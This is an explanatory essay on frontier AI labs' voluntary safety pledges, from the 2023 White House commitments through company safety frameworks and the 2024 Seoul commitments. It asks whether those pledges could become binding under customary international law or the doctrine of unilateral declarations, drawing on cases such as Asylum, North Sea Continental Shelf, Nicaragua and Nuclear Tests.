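# Are frontier AI labs' voluntary safety pledges becoming binding obligations?

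## What have frontier AI labs promised?

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models to limit the severe risks those models may pose. Since 2023, companies have made them at the White House, at international summits and in policies on their own websites, nearly always voluntarily. Whether these promises are becoming obligations depends partly on statutes and courts, and partly on customary international law, the unwritten law that arises when states follow a general practice because they accept it as law. In both cases, much depends on the wording of the promises, which varies.

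A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The pledges concern extreme risks, such as a model coaching a beginner through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems by itself. Much of their language is about model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The pledges also rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do.

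### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full. The companies would red-team their models, using their own staff and outsiders. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and video. They would publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The last two promises, to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, have little to do with severe risk.

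The red-teaming promise is the most detailed. It covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself. But promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear from the text whether "current" means July 2023 or the time of a model's release. On the first reading, the promises cover almost every major model released since July 2023, but on the second they exclude any model even slightly weaker than a rival's best.

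Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight promises but applies them instead to models more powerful than the best that the company itself has produced. This was probably the only way to make the promises meaningful for a firm such as Adobe, which was not competing to build the most powerful general model.

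The 2023 commitments have no deadline, but the companies meant them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The seven original companies chose to start "immediately", according to the fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The Biden administration described the July promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and the September round as a bridge to government action. In its preamble to the July text, the administration also wrote that companies "have a duty" to make sure their products are safe, but the word "duty" does not appear in the list that the companies accepted.

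No inspector or auditor appears anywhere in either version. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noticed a further gap soon after the July announcement. As Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out, the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. On the wording of the list, a company could find a serious danger, report it, release the model anyway and still have done everything it promised. (The White House returned to the method of negotiated pledges with an Accord in September 2026.)

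### Safety frameworks and the if-then commitment

Safety frameworks were an attempt to close that gap. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models and is now called METR, developed the idea, and the researcher Paul Christiano contributed much of the design. The first safety framework was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, through either more computing power or better methods.

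A week later the testers, METR, published their own account of what such a policy needs, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wrote that a developer should state which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, what protections it would then need, how it will test for warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can verify all this. In a passage it revised that October, METR added that it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

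The core of a framework is an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Such a commitment needs a capability threshold, an evaluation that can detect when a model is near it, and a required safeguard. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on it, which is part of its appeal. Those who don't expect such models soon expect the commitment to require little beyond testing.

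Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second level. A model would reach the third, ASL-3, if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. Catastrophic harm meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs that it could replicate itself.

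Anthropic promised to test every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, so that it would have warning before a model reached the threshold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger begins. A model just below the warning point would pass, but it would be tested again after at most a fourfold increase, before it reached the danger level.

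Anthropic promised to put the required safeguards in place if a test gave a warning. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would make its security strong enough that hackers without state backing were unlikely to steal the weights. If those security measures were not ready, it would stop training. Before deploying an ASL-3 model, it would have leading experts try to get seriously useful help with mass-casualty weapons from the model, and would deploy it only if they failed. Anthropic also promised to pause scaling or hold back new models if it could scale faster than it could meet the safety requirements for the relevant level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

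The policy also gave Anthropic ways to change or relax its commitments. Its board could amend the document after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies. Anthropic could also imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. This is an early example of an escape clause, a term that lets a company relax its own requirements. METR's account, published a week after the policy, also allowed some flexibility of this kind, provided the developer openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic kept the job of checking compliance inside the company, with a Responsible Scaling Officer reporting each quarter to the board and the trust.

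OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks of the same general type, but the first version of Google DeepMind's was much looser. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI's first version allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's first version did not tie particular safeguards to particular thresholds. If a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols".

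OpenAI later reduced its scheme to two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability could open new ones. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This designation required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework two weeks before the Astra announcement.

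### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its framework and hoped other labs would follow. It also welcomed the British government's support for the idea. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The White House had dealt mostly with American firms, but this list included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex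 (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brings the total to twenty.

The companies undertake to develop and deploy their models responsibly "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments", and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France (full text in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The original sixteen companies had almost nine months before that summit opened on 10 February 2025, and the four that joined later had three days, if the same deadline applied to them.

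Most of the eight numbered paragraphs describe what the framework and the work behind it should contain. Companies are to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment. They are to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and decide in advance what to do if they cannot. In the strongest sentence in any of the joint pledges, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. But the companies set those thresholds themselves, with "input from trusted actors", which includes their home governments only "as appropriate".

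The sixteen companies also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that restates the eight White House commitments from 2023 in slightly different words. This extended those commitments to companies that had never signed them.

As in Washington, the signatories named nobody to check whether they kept their commitments. They promised to be public about how they carry out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders take part. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes the computer scientist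 Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the pledge but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Who received the promises

The White House and Seoul commitments are promises to governments in the sense that governments negotiated and announced them, although the public was plainly an intended audience too. Several labs made a smaller promise of this kind at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when they agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release, as Computer Weekly reported. In all these cases the companies made the promises, and the governments that hosted them did not thereby commit to anything about how labs behave.

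Safety frameworks are promises to the public. Anthropic introduced its policy as "a public commitment", and no government countersigned it. Promises among companies are fewer and vaguer. Five days after the July 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for identifying best practices. Anthropic's first policy also included plans to share information about incidents with other labs. Under another provision, Anthropic's contracts with firms that distribute its models would have to require similar safety measures from those firms. This is the only place in the early texts where a lab planned to use an ordinary binding contract.

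### Six candidate rules

Together, these documents contain dozens of promises. Many, such as those about marking AI-generated images or curing diseases, are unrelated to severe risk. Six recur often enough, and are specific enough, to check for signs that they are becoming law. These candidate rules are to publish a framework, test before release, publish the results, secure model weights, give outside evaluators access, and stop if the risk cannot be controlled.

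| Candidate rule | White House, 2023 | Anthropic's first framework, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | No, though companies disclose their safety procedures in reports | Yes; the policy is one, and updates are public | Yes, before the summit in France |
| Test before release | Yes, red-teaming for major releases within scope | Yes, at fixed intervals, during training as well | Yes; testing during training only "as appropriate" |
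| Publish the results | Yes, where disclosure is responsible | "Where possible", sometimes after a delay | In part, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets |
| Secure model weights | Yes, for unreleased weights | Yes, with stricter security at each level | Yes, for unreleased weights |
| Admit outside evaluators | In part; companies draw on independent experts | In part; expert red-teaming at ASL-3, with no general right of access | In part; external red-teaming, and outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
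| Stop if the risk cannot be controlled | No | Yes, by pausing training or delaying release | Yes, "in the extreme" |

Every column includes pledges to secure model weights and to test models before release, with few conditions. Every column also includes outside evaluation, but the company controls who gets access and what they see. Of the pledges described here, only the one made at Bletchley gave a named public body access before release. The earliest text does not include the promise to stop.

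The company frameworks that came later vary in a similar way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve published by December 2025. All but Naver's contained measures to secure model weights. Nine set out conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. The difference matters because a company that promises only to withhold a dangerous model from customers may still build it, store its weights and use it internally. METR also compared the frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53, which now address some of the same subjects.

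## When does a common practice become customary law?

States and companies regularly do many things that no law requires. To distinguish binding customs from habits, international lawyers start with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. The article lists the kinds of law the Court applies, including "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law".

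That phrase contains a two-part test. There must be a general practice, and states must accept it as law. Lawyers often call this acceptance *opinio juris*, the conviction that the law requires or permits what one is doing. The wording goes back to a committee of jurists that the League of Nations set up in 1920, and lawyers have often criticized it. Read literally, it treats a custom as evidence of a practice, when the practice is evidence of the custom. But it is still accepted everywhere as the authentic definition, as Haggenmacher (2021) observed in *An archaeological look at 'international custom'*.

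The fullest official guide to the test is the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, produced it after asking governments in January 2017 to comment on a draft. The text is not a treaty, but the Court has recognised that the Commission's findings on custom can carry particular weight. The Commission requires separate evidence of practice and of its acceptance as law. Even widespread practice is only usage without that acceptance, and a belief about the law that no practice supports is "mere aspiration".

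### What makes a practice general

Any branch of government can create state practice. Statutes, court rulings, diplomatic notes and naval patrols all count, and so do words alone, such as a protest against another state's conduct. Inaction can count too, but only if it is deliberate. Other states must also know about the conduct.

A practice is general only if enough states follow it, those states are representative, and they follow it consistently. The Commission gave no number for "enough" because some situations arise far more often than others. A rule about diplomats may need a great deal of practice because all states engage in diplomacy, while a rule that few states have had the chance to apply may need much less.

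The states that take part should reflect the range of interests and regions involved, and above all they should include the "specially affected" states, those that the rule affects most. Establishing a rule on foreign investment, for example, requires looking at the countries that receive capital as well as those that send it. The International Law Commission added that "specially affected" does not mean powerful. For a rule about frontier AI, the few states that host frontier labs would have to take part, but arguably many others would matter too, since a model developed in one country can do harm in any other.

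To count as consistent, a practice must be nearly uniform. In a 1951 dispute over Norwegian fishing waters, the Court refused to recognise an alleged ten-mile rule because some states had adopted that limit and others a different one. In the same judgment, it gave little weight to a few contradictions in Norway's own record. The Commission says that a state's mixed record should be read as a whole, and gives Greece as an example. One Greek court had ruled that foreign states had no immunity for certain acts of their armed forces in wartime, but another Greek court, the government and later the original court itself disagreed. The International Court concluded that Greek practice as a whole contradicted the claim that the first ruling seemed to support.

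No minimum period applies. The Court held in 1969 that a short period does not by itself prevent a custom from forming, provided that practice during it was extensive and virtually uniform. The law of the sea and of outer space has sometimes developed quickly. Some time must still pass, and the Commission rejected the idea of "instant custom". The labs' pledges date from 2023, and their recency alone doesn't disqualify them, but there have been fewer occasions to see whether labs keep them when doing so is against their interests.

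### Too much contradiction: the Asylum case

Peru put down a military rebellion on the day it broke out, 3 October 1948. The government blamed the American People's Revolutionary Alliance, outlawed the party and set out to prosecute its leader, Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre. He apparently hid for three months, then took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima on 3 January 1949. Colombia declared him a political refugee and asked Peru to guarantee his safe departure. Peru refused, and the dispute went to the Court.

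Colombia claimed that a state granting asylum may make a binding decision on its own about whether the refugee's offence is political or an ordinary crime. Peru would have had to accept Colombia's decision. Colombia relied partly on treaties and partly on a custom that it said existed among Latin American states.

In the *Asylum Case (Colombia / Peru)* (1950), the International Court of Justice required Colombia to prove "a constant and uniform usage" that states treated as a right of the state granting asylum and a duty of the local state. Colombia cited many cases in which embassies had granted asylum and the local government had respected it. But it could not show that the embassies had invoked the rule it needed, or that governments had obeyed that rule as a duty and not for political convenience. The treaties were also weak evidence, because at most eleven states had ratified the 1933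 convention that contained the rule, and only two had ratified a similar one from 1939. The Court found "so much uncertainty and contradiction" that it could not identify a settled usage.

The judges required the practice to support the specific right being claimed. Asylum in embassies was common in Latin America, but plenty of evidence of this did not establish a right to classify the offence with binding effect. This is a good reason to test the six candidate rules one at a time, since publishing a framework every year does not show that a lab would stop training a dangerous model.

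The Court also found that embassies that granted asylum usually asked at once for a guarantee of safe passage out of the country, without waiting for the government to demand that the refugee leave. The embassy wanted the refugee to leave, and the government was often happy to see an opponent go abroad. The judges thought this shared interest was enough to explain the practice, so it did not oblige Peru to guarantee safe passage.

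Colombia was alleging a regional custom, and the Commission accepts that a custom can bind a small group of states, or even just two. The states need not be neighbours, and a shared activity could connect them. A custom among the handful of states that host frontier labs is therefore conceivable. It would be harder to prove than a general custom in one respect, because every state in the group must have accepted the practice as law.

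### Acting alike without feeling bound: the North Sea cases

Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the North Sea continental shelf, the seabed that extends outwards from the coast. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted an equidistance line, on which every point is equally far from the nearest points on the two coasts. Germany's coast bends inwards, so this method would have left it a small share. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf prescribed equidistance in some circumstances, but it did not bind Germany. Denmark and the Netherlands therefore had to argue that equidistance had become a general rule of law in some other way, and one of their arguments was that it had become customary law.

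Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen instances in which states had used equidistance or planned to. The International Court of Justice ruled against them in February 1969, by 11 votes to 6 according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. In its *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* judgment, the Court discounted nearly all of the examples. Over half the states concerned had joined the 1958 convention or soon did, and were presumably just applying the treaty. The others may have found the method convenient, and there was "not a shred of evidence" that they thought custom required it. Most of the examples also involved countries facing each other across the water. Germany and its neighbours lie side by side, and equidistance can produce much more lopsided results between adjacent countries.

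Far more examples would not have helped, because the Court required conduct that shows a belief that the practice is "rendered obligatory by the existence of a rule of law requiring it". States follow many ceremonial practices almost without exception, but out of courtesy or tradition rather than a sense of legal duty. The Commission gives the example of the red carpet for visiting heads of state.

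According to the Commission, a state gives no evidence of custom if it follows a practice only because a treaty or its own domestic law requires it, or if it regards itself as free to stop. In a 1960 case, Portugal argued that its armed forces had a right to cross Indian territory to reach Portuguese enclaves because the authorities had always let them through. The Court held that a need for permission ruled out a right, even if permission had never been refused. By analogy, a lab that has always let outside evaluators in, but reserves the right to turn them away, has not treated access as a duty.

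The clearest evidence that a state accepts a practice as law is a public statement on its behalf that the law requires the conduct. If the state says at the time that no such rule exists, that statement can stop its conduct from counting as evidence of acceptance. Conduct that places a heavy burden on a state, or goes against its obvious interests, is better evidence than conduct that suits it. Silence can also be evidence if a state knew what others were doing and had reason to object.

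### Breaches that confirm a rule: the Nicaragua case

Nicaragua sued the United States over mines in Nicaraguan waters and American support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the UN Charter and other multilateral treaties directly. The judges therefore had to work out the customary rules on force and intervention, which states break fairly often.

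The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) is the leading authority on how to treat breaches of a customary rule. The Court did not require perfect compliance, only that states generally followed the rule and generally treated departures from it as breaches, not as signs that a new rule was forming. A state that seems to break a rule but defends itself by pointing to an exception within the rule confirms it, even if the defence fails.

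This applied to the United States, whose legal justification was collective self-defence, an accepted exception to the ban on force. American officials had also sometimes given political reasons for intervening in other countries, such as a government's ideology or the size of its arsenal. The Court treated these as statements of policy because the United States had not claimed a new legal right to intervene on those grounds. If it had claimed such a right, and other states had agreed in principle, the law might have begun to change.

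The significance of a departure therefore depends on how the actor explains it and how others respond. But this argument assumes a rule that states already recognise. If nobody has yet accepted a rule, an actor that departs from its stated policy and cites an exception in that policy may show only that it knows what the policy says.

### Fifty years of non-use: the Nuclear Weapons opinion

When the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, no state had used one in war since 1945. States that thought the weapons illegal argued that this half-century of restraint reflected a legal duty. States that relied on nuclear weapons replied that circumstances justifying their use had fortunately not arisen. They had never given up deterrence, the policy of threatening to use the weapons in response to an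 attack.

In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice declined to find a customary ban on the use of nuclear weapons. In a passage that the United Nations commentary quotes, it found states "profoundly divided" on whether non-use expressed a legal conviction. Where such a division exists, a practice is not accepted as law. The Court did see a "nascent *opinio juris*", or emerging legal conviction, but held that continuing adherence to deterrence stood in the way of a specific prohibition. Other rules, including the laws of war, still applied to nuclear weapons, so the lack of a customary ban did not make them lawful.

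Restraint is weak evidence because it can have many causes. The Court's predecessor held much the same in 1927, in a case about a collision at sea. States had seldom prosecuted foreign sailors over collisions, but this could show a custom only if they had held back out of a sense of duty. Similarly, a lab that has promised to stop if a risk cannot be controlled, and has never met such a risk, has kept its promise, but its record is very little evidence of whether it feels obliged to stop.

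### States that object

The Court added in the Asylum case that even if some Latin American states shared the custom Colombia alleged, Colombia could not have invoked it against Peru, because Peru had repudiated it by not ratifying the conventions of 1933 and 1939. Lawyers often cite this remark as an early source of the persistent objector rule, under which a state is not bound by a custom it opposed from the start.

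The Commission set strict conditions for a state to exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting. The state must object while the rule is still forming, because a later objection has no effect. It must object clearly, let other states know, and keep objecting whenever silence would suggest that it has given up. If it drops the objection, the rule binds it. The state has to prove that it meets these conditions. The Commission left open how they apply to peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which no state may depart.

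The Commission gives the example of states that opposed twelve-mile territorial seas. Some of them hoped to keep a narrower limit as the general rule, or at least to avoid having the wider one enforced against them. A large enough group of objectors can prevent a rule from forming. A government that doesn't want duties concerning frontier AI therefore has good reason to object early.

### How can a state believe in a duty that does not exist yet?

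Under the test in the North Sea cases, a practice becomes customary law only after enough states have followed it in the belief that the law already requires it. It seems to follow that the first states to adopt any new custom were wrong about the law.

It is odd, though not illogical, to say that custom begins as a mistaken belief about the law and becomes true as more states share it, because governments have legal advisers whose job is to know what the law is.

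It seems more plausible that custom often begins with a claim than with a mistake about existing law. A government can assert a right while knowing that the law is unsettled, and wait to see whether other states object or make the same claim. The law of the continental shelf began this way. In September 1945 the United States announced, in the Truman Proclamation, that coastal states had a natural and exclusive right to the shelf off their shores. Other states made similar proclamations. According to the International Court of Justice, the American proclamation soon came to be seen as the starting point of the law on the subject, and by 1958 states regarded the basic right as established or at least emerging custom. The Nicaragua judgment allows for the same process when it discusses states that rely on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception".

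This explanation works better for rights than for duties, and all six candidate rules are duties. A state has an obvious reason to claim the oil under its coastal waters, but much less reason to announce that the law obliges it to do something expensive. The claim that a state has a duty will usually have to come from other states that want it to behave differently, and the state will have to accept their demand as a legal one.

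Another answer is that custom rests on consent, which states give tacitly by going along with a practice. This view doesn't require states to hold a false belief, but *Customary international law*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes it as circular too, because silence counts as consent only if some rule already gives it that effect. The Commission kept the Latin term *opinio juris* partly because it may better convey legal conviction rather than formal consent.

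The Commission mostly avoided the problem. Its conclusions cover how to identify existing rules, not how rules form, although it admitted that the two are hard to separate. This is usually good enough for a judge, who can ask whether states accept the rule now and ignore what the first states to follow it thought. It is less helpful for the AI pledges, where the question is whether a rule is forming. The most telling evidence of that would be states demanding some conduct as a matter of law, and other states complying for that reason.

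### Can one element make up for the other?

In 1987 the American scholar Frederic Kirgis proposed that the two elements work on a sliding scale. A very frequent and consistent practice needs little or no separate proof of belief, as long as nothing shows that states acted for other reasons. If states have made their belief very clear, less consistent practice is enough. The Nicaragua judgment partly supports this view. The Court inferred that states accepted the ban on force largely from their attitudes to General Assembly resolutions and similar declarations, even though states had often used force.

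The Court described its own method differently. Both governments agreed that custom prohibited the use of force, but the judges held that their agreement was not enough, because practice had to confirm the belief. The Commission was firmer. It said that nobody may infer one element merely from the other, and that theories favouring one of them "have not been adopted by States or in the case law".

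The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. The Commission accepted that practice by relatively few states might be enough if other states generally accept it as law, and that cases about prohibitions tend to depend mainly on acceptance, since there is often little to observe when states refrain from something. This comes close to a sliding scale, where more of one element can make up for less of the other but both must be present.

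The choice of theory may not matter much for the labs' pledges. Even on Kirgis's version, frequent practice does not become customary law if the evidence shows that those who follow it feel no obligation. The Seoul text calls its own commitments voluntary, which is evidence that the labs feel no obligation.

### What "emerging" means

People use "emerging" for several different situations. States may be acting more and more alike while still believing they are free to stop. They may increasingly declare that a rule exists, or should exist, while their conduct lags behind, which is roughly what the Court found with nuclear weapons. Sometimes the word means only that a group of experts has proposed a rule.

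Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance was already emerging custom before 1958 and that the conference had "crystallized" it by putting it in a treaty. The Court found that the International Law Commission had proposed equidistance "with considerable hesitation, somewhat on an experimental basis". It also doubted that the treaty provision was suited to becoming a general rule, because states had to try to reach agreement first, equidistance gave way to "special circumstances" that had no settled definition, and states could enter reservations when they joined. A safety pledge with a broad escape clause raises similar doubts about whether it could become a general rule.

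An emerging rule does not bind anyone yet. A customary rule exists once there is a general practice that states accept as law, and not before. The persistent objector rule depends on this, because a state must be free to oppose a rule, or act differently, while the rule is still forming. An emerging rule may also never become law, as the North Sea and nuclear examples show. States still have reason to watch emerging rules, since silence while a rule is forming may later count as acceptance.

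### Five questions for each candidate rule

The judgments and the Commission's conclusions suggest five questions to ask about each of the six promises.

1. Whose conduct counts? Custom comes mainly from what states do, and the Commission gives the conduct of companies only an indirect role.
2. How general is the practice? It must extend to a representative range of states, including those that the rule affects most, and it must concern this particular promise, not AI safety in general.
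3. How consistent is it? Some lapses are tolerable, but a practice in which everyone chooses a different limit is not a practice of following one rule.
4. How do people treat departures? Criticism of a departure as a breach supports the rule, and so does an excuse that relies on a recognised exception. Indifference, or a claim that no rule ever applied, counts against it.
5. Is the practice accepted as law? Commercial advantage, reputation, courtesy or a duty under some statute may explain the same conduct, so there has to be separate evidence that states regard it as a requirement of international law.

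## Can the conduct of companies create custom?

On the standard account, companies' conduct cannot create custom, which comes from what states do and accept as law. Nearly every pledge described so far came from a company. Under the fourth of the International Law Commission's conclusions on custom, which the UN General Assembly took note of in *Identification of customary international law* (2018), the practice that counts is "primarily" that of states, and in certain cases that of international organisations. The conduct of anyone else "is not practice that contributes to the formation, or expression," of custom, though it may be relevant when lawyers assess the practice of states and international organisations.

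Under the United Nations commentary, the conduct of transnational corporations, private individuals and armed groups, among others, does not count as practice that creates custom. Their conduct can still matter indirectly, by prompting states to act or by recording what states have done. The International Committee of the Red Cross does both. Governments react to its appeals about the laws of war, and its publications help lawyers find out how governments behave, but only the governments' behaviour counts as practice. A lab that publishes a safety framework therefore creates no practice, even if every other lab does the same. A government may create practice if it responds by endorsing or requiring such frameworks.

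International organisations are treated differently from companies because states create them and give them powers. The clearest example is the European Union, whose conduct takes the place of its members' conduct in fields where they have given it exclusive authority. No state has given a frontier lab that kind of authority. The nearest to an exception among the Seoul signatories is the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to a research council of the Abu Dhabi government. The commentary treats a state's commercial activities as its own conduct, so the institute's pledge might count as practice of the United Arab Emirates, but one government laboratory would add little to a general practice.

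### Counting what the governments did

The obvious response to the objection is to look at the conduct of the governments that sought and announced the pledges, rather than the companies that made them. The commentary lists "the giving of administrative guidance to the private sector" among the kinds of conduct that can be state practice, and asking companies for safety promises is at least close to that. It also gives weight to what governments do in connection with resolutions adopted at intergovernmental conferences, even if the resolutions are non-binding. But no such resolution can create a rule of custom by itself, and the Seoul commitments are even further from doing so because they were adopted by companies rather than governments.

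The harder problem is identifying which rule the governments' conduct could support, because, as in the Asylum case, the practice has to match the exact rule claimed. When a government invites labs to promise that they will test their models, its own conduct consists of inviting, announcing and perhaps following up. If enough states did this because they thought the law required it, the resulting rule would be that states must seek such promises, or that they must supervise the labs on their territory. A lab that skipped its tests would not break a rule about supervision, although its home state might if it failed to act. To impose a duty to test on the lab, the state would probably need a statute or a licence condition.

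Some of the most relevant government conduct may not yet count as state practice, because a confidential arrangement between a lab and a government testing body doesn't count until other states know about it.

States could in principle make a customary rule that binds companies directly, as they have done with rebels. The Special Court for Sierra Leone held that customary law obliges insurgents to observe the Geneva Conventions' minimum rules for civil wars, although insurgents had no part in making those rules. *How to Cope with Diversity While Preserving Unity in Customary International Law?* (Fortin, 2018) concludes more generally that custom can bind many kinds of actor but will struggle if many kinds of actor make it. A customary duty on labs is therefore conceivable, provided that states create it. They would have to accept that international law itself places duties on the companies,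 and to act on that view, for example by accusing a foreign lab of breaking international law. The White House and Seoul texts contain no claim that international law places such duties on companies. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) includes custom among the ways new AI rules might appear, but describes it as the result of new behaviour by states.

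### Promises that bind on their own

International law has another doctrine that looks better suited to the labs' pledges, because it requires only one public statement by one actor. It comes from separate cases that Australia and New Zealand brought against France at the International Court of Justice over nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and several ministers said publicly that the 1974 round of atmospheric tests would be the last. A French note to New Zealand in June had qualified this with the words "in the normal course of events". Later statements omitted the qualification, and in October the defence minister confirmed that he had left it out.

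In New Zealand's case against France over nuclear tests, the International Court of Justice (1974) ruled, by nine votes to six, that there was nothing left to decide because France had already bound itself to stop. A state that makes a public declaration and intends to be bound by it takes on a legal obligation, even if the declaration is not in writing and nobody accepts it, replies to it or gives anything in return. The judges said it made no difference that France had always denied that any existing law required it to end the tests.

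The *Nuclear Tests* doctrine is attractive here because under it someone with no prior duty can create one by promising, which is roughly what people hope the labs have done. Under the customary test, a denial of any duty counts heavily against a rule.

But the doctrine covers only states. The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) restated it in ten guiding principles, the second of which says that "any State" can bind itself in this way. The principles allow a state to address its declaration to "other entities", so a government could make a binding promise to a company, but they do not provide for a company to make one. They also limit who can speak for a state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers always can, and the Court has accepted that ministers with technical portfolios may sometimes do so within their own field. A technology minister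 could perhaps commit a country to testing every frontier model before release, but that would bind the country, not the labs.

Most of the labs' pledges would probably not be binding even if the doctrine of unilateral declarations extended to companies. A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and under the International Law Commission's principles, doubtful terms are read narrowly. Several of the Seoul commitments are hedged, and even the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself.

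Revocation is a further difficulty. A state cannot withdraw a binding declaration arbitrarily, and whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends partly on what the declaration said about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. The Court refused to read into the French statements "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". Anthropic's first framework, by contrast, expressly allowed the board to amend it. A customer or government that had relied on the framework would have an argument against its withdrawal, but a weaker one than New Zealand had.

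### Should those whom a rule binds help to make it?

Some scholars think the Commission should have let the practice of more non-state actors count towards custom. The fullest debate is about armed groups, and a few official bodies have sided with these scholars. In the *Tadić* case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the practice of armed groups as "instrumental" in forming the customary rules on civil war, and a UN inquiry into Darfur took a similar view. According to *The Practice of Non-state Armed Groups* (2022), a critical survey, there is little other support for this view, and the tribunal's later judgments tended to return to the practice of states.

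The reformers have two main arguments. The first is that if custom draws its authority from the conduct of those it binds, it is unfair to bind armed groups by rules they had no part in making. The second is that armed groups may be more likely to follow rules they see as their own. Some, including the FARC in Colombia, have rejected rules because states alone wrote them.

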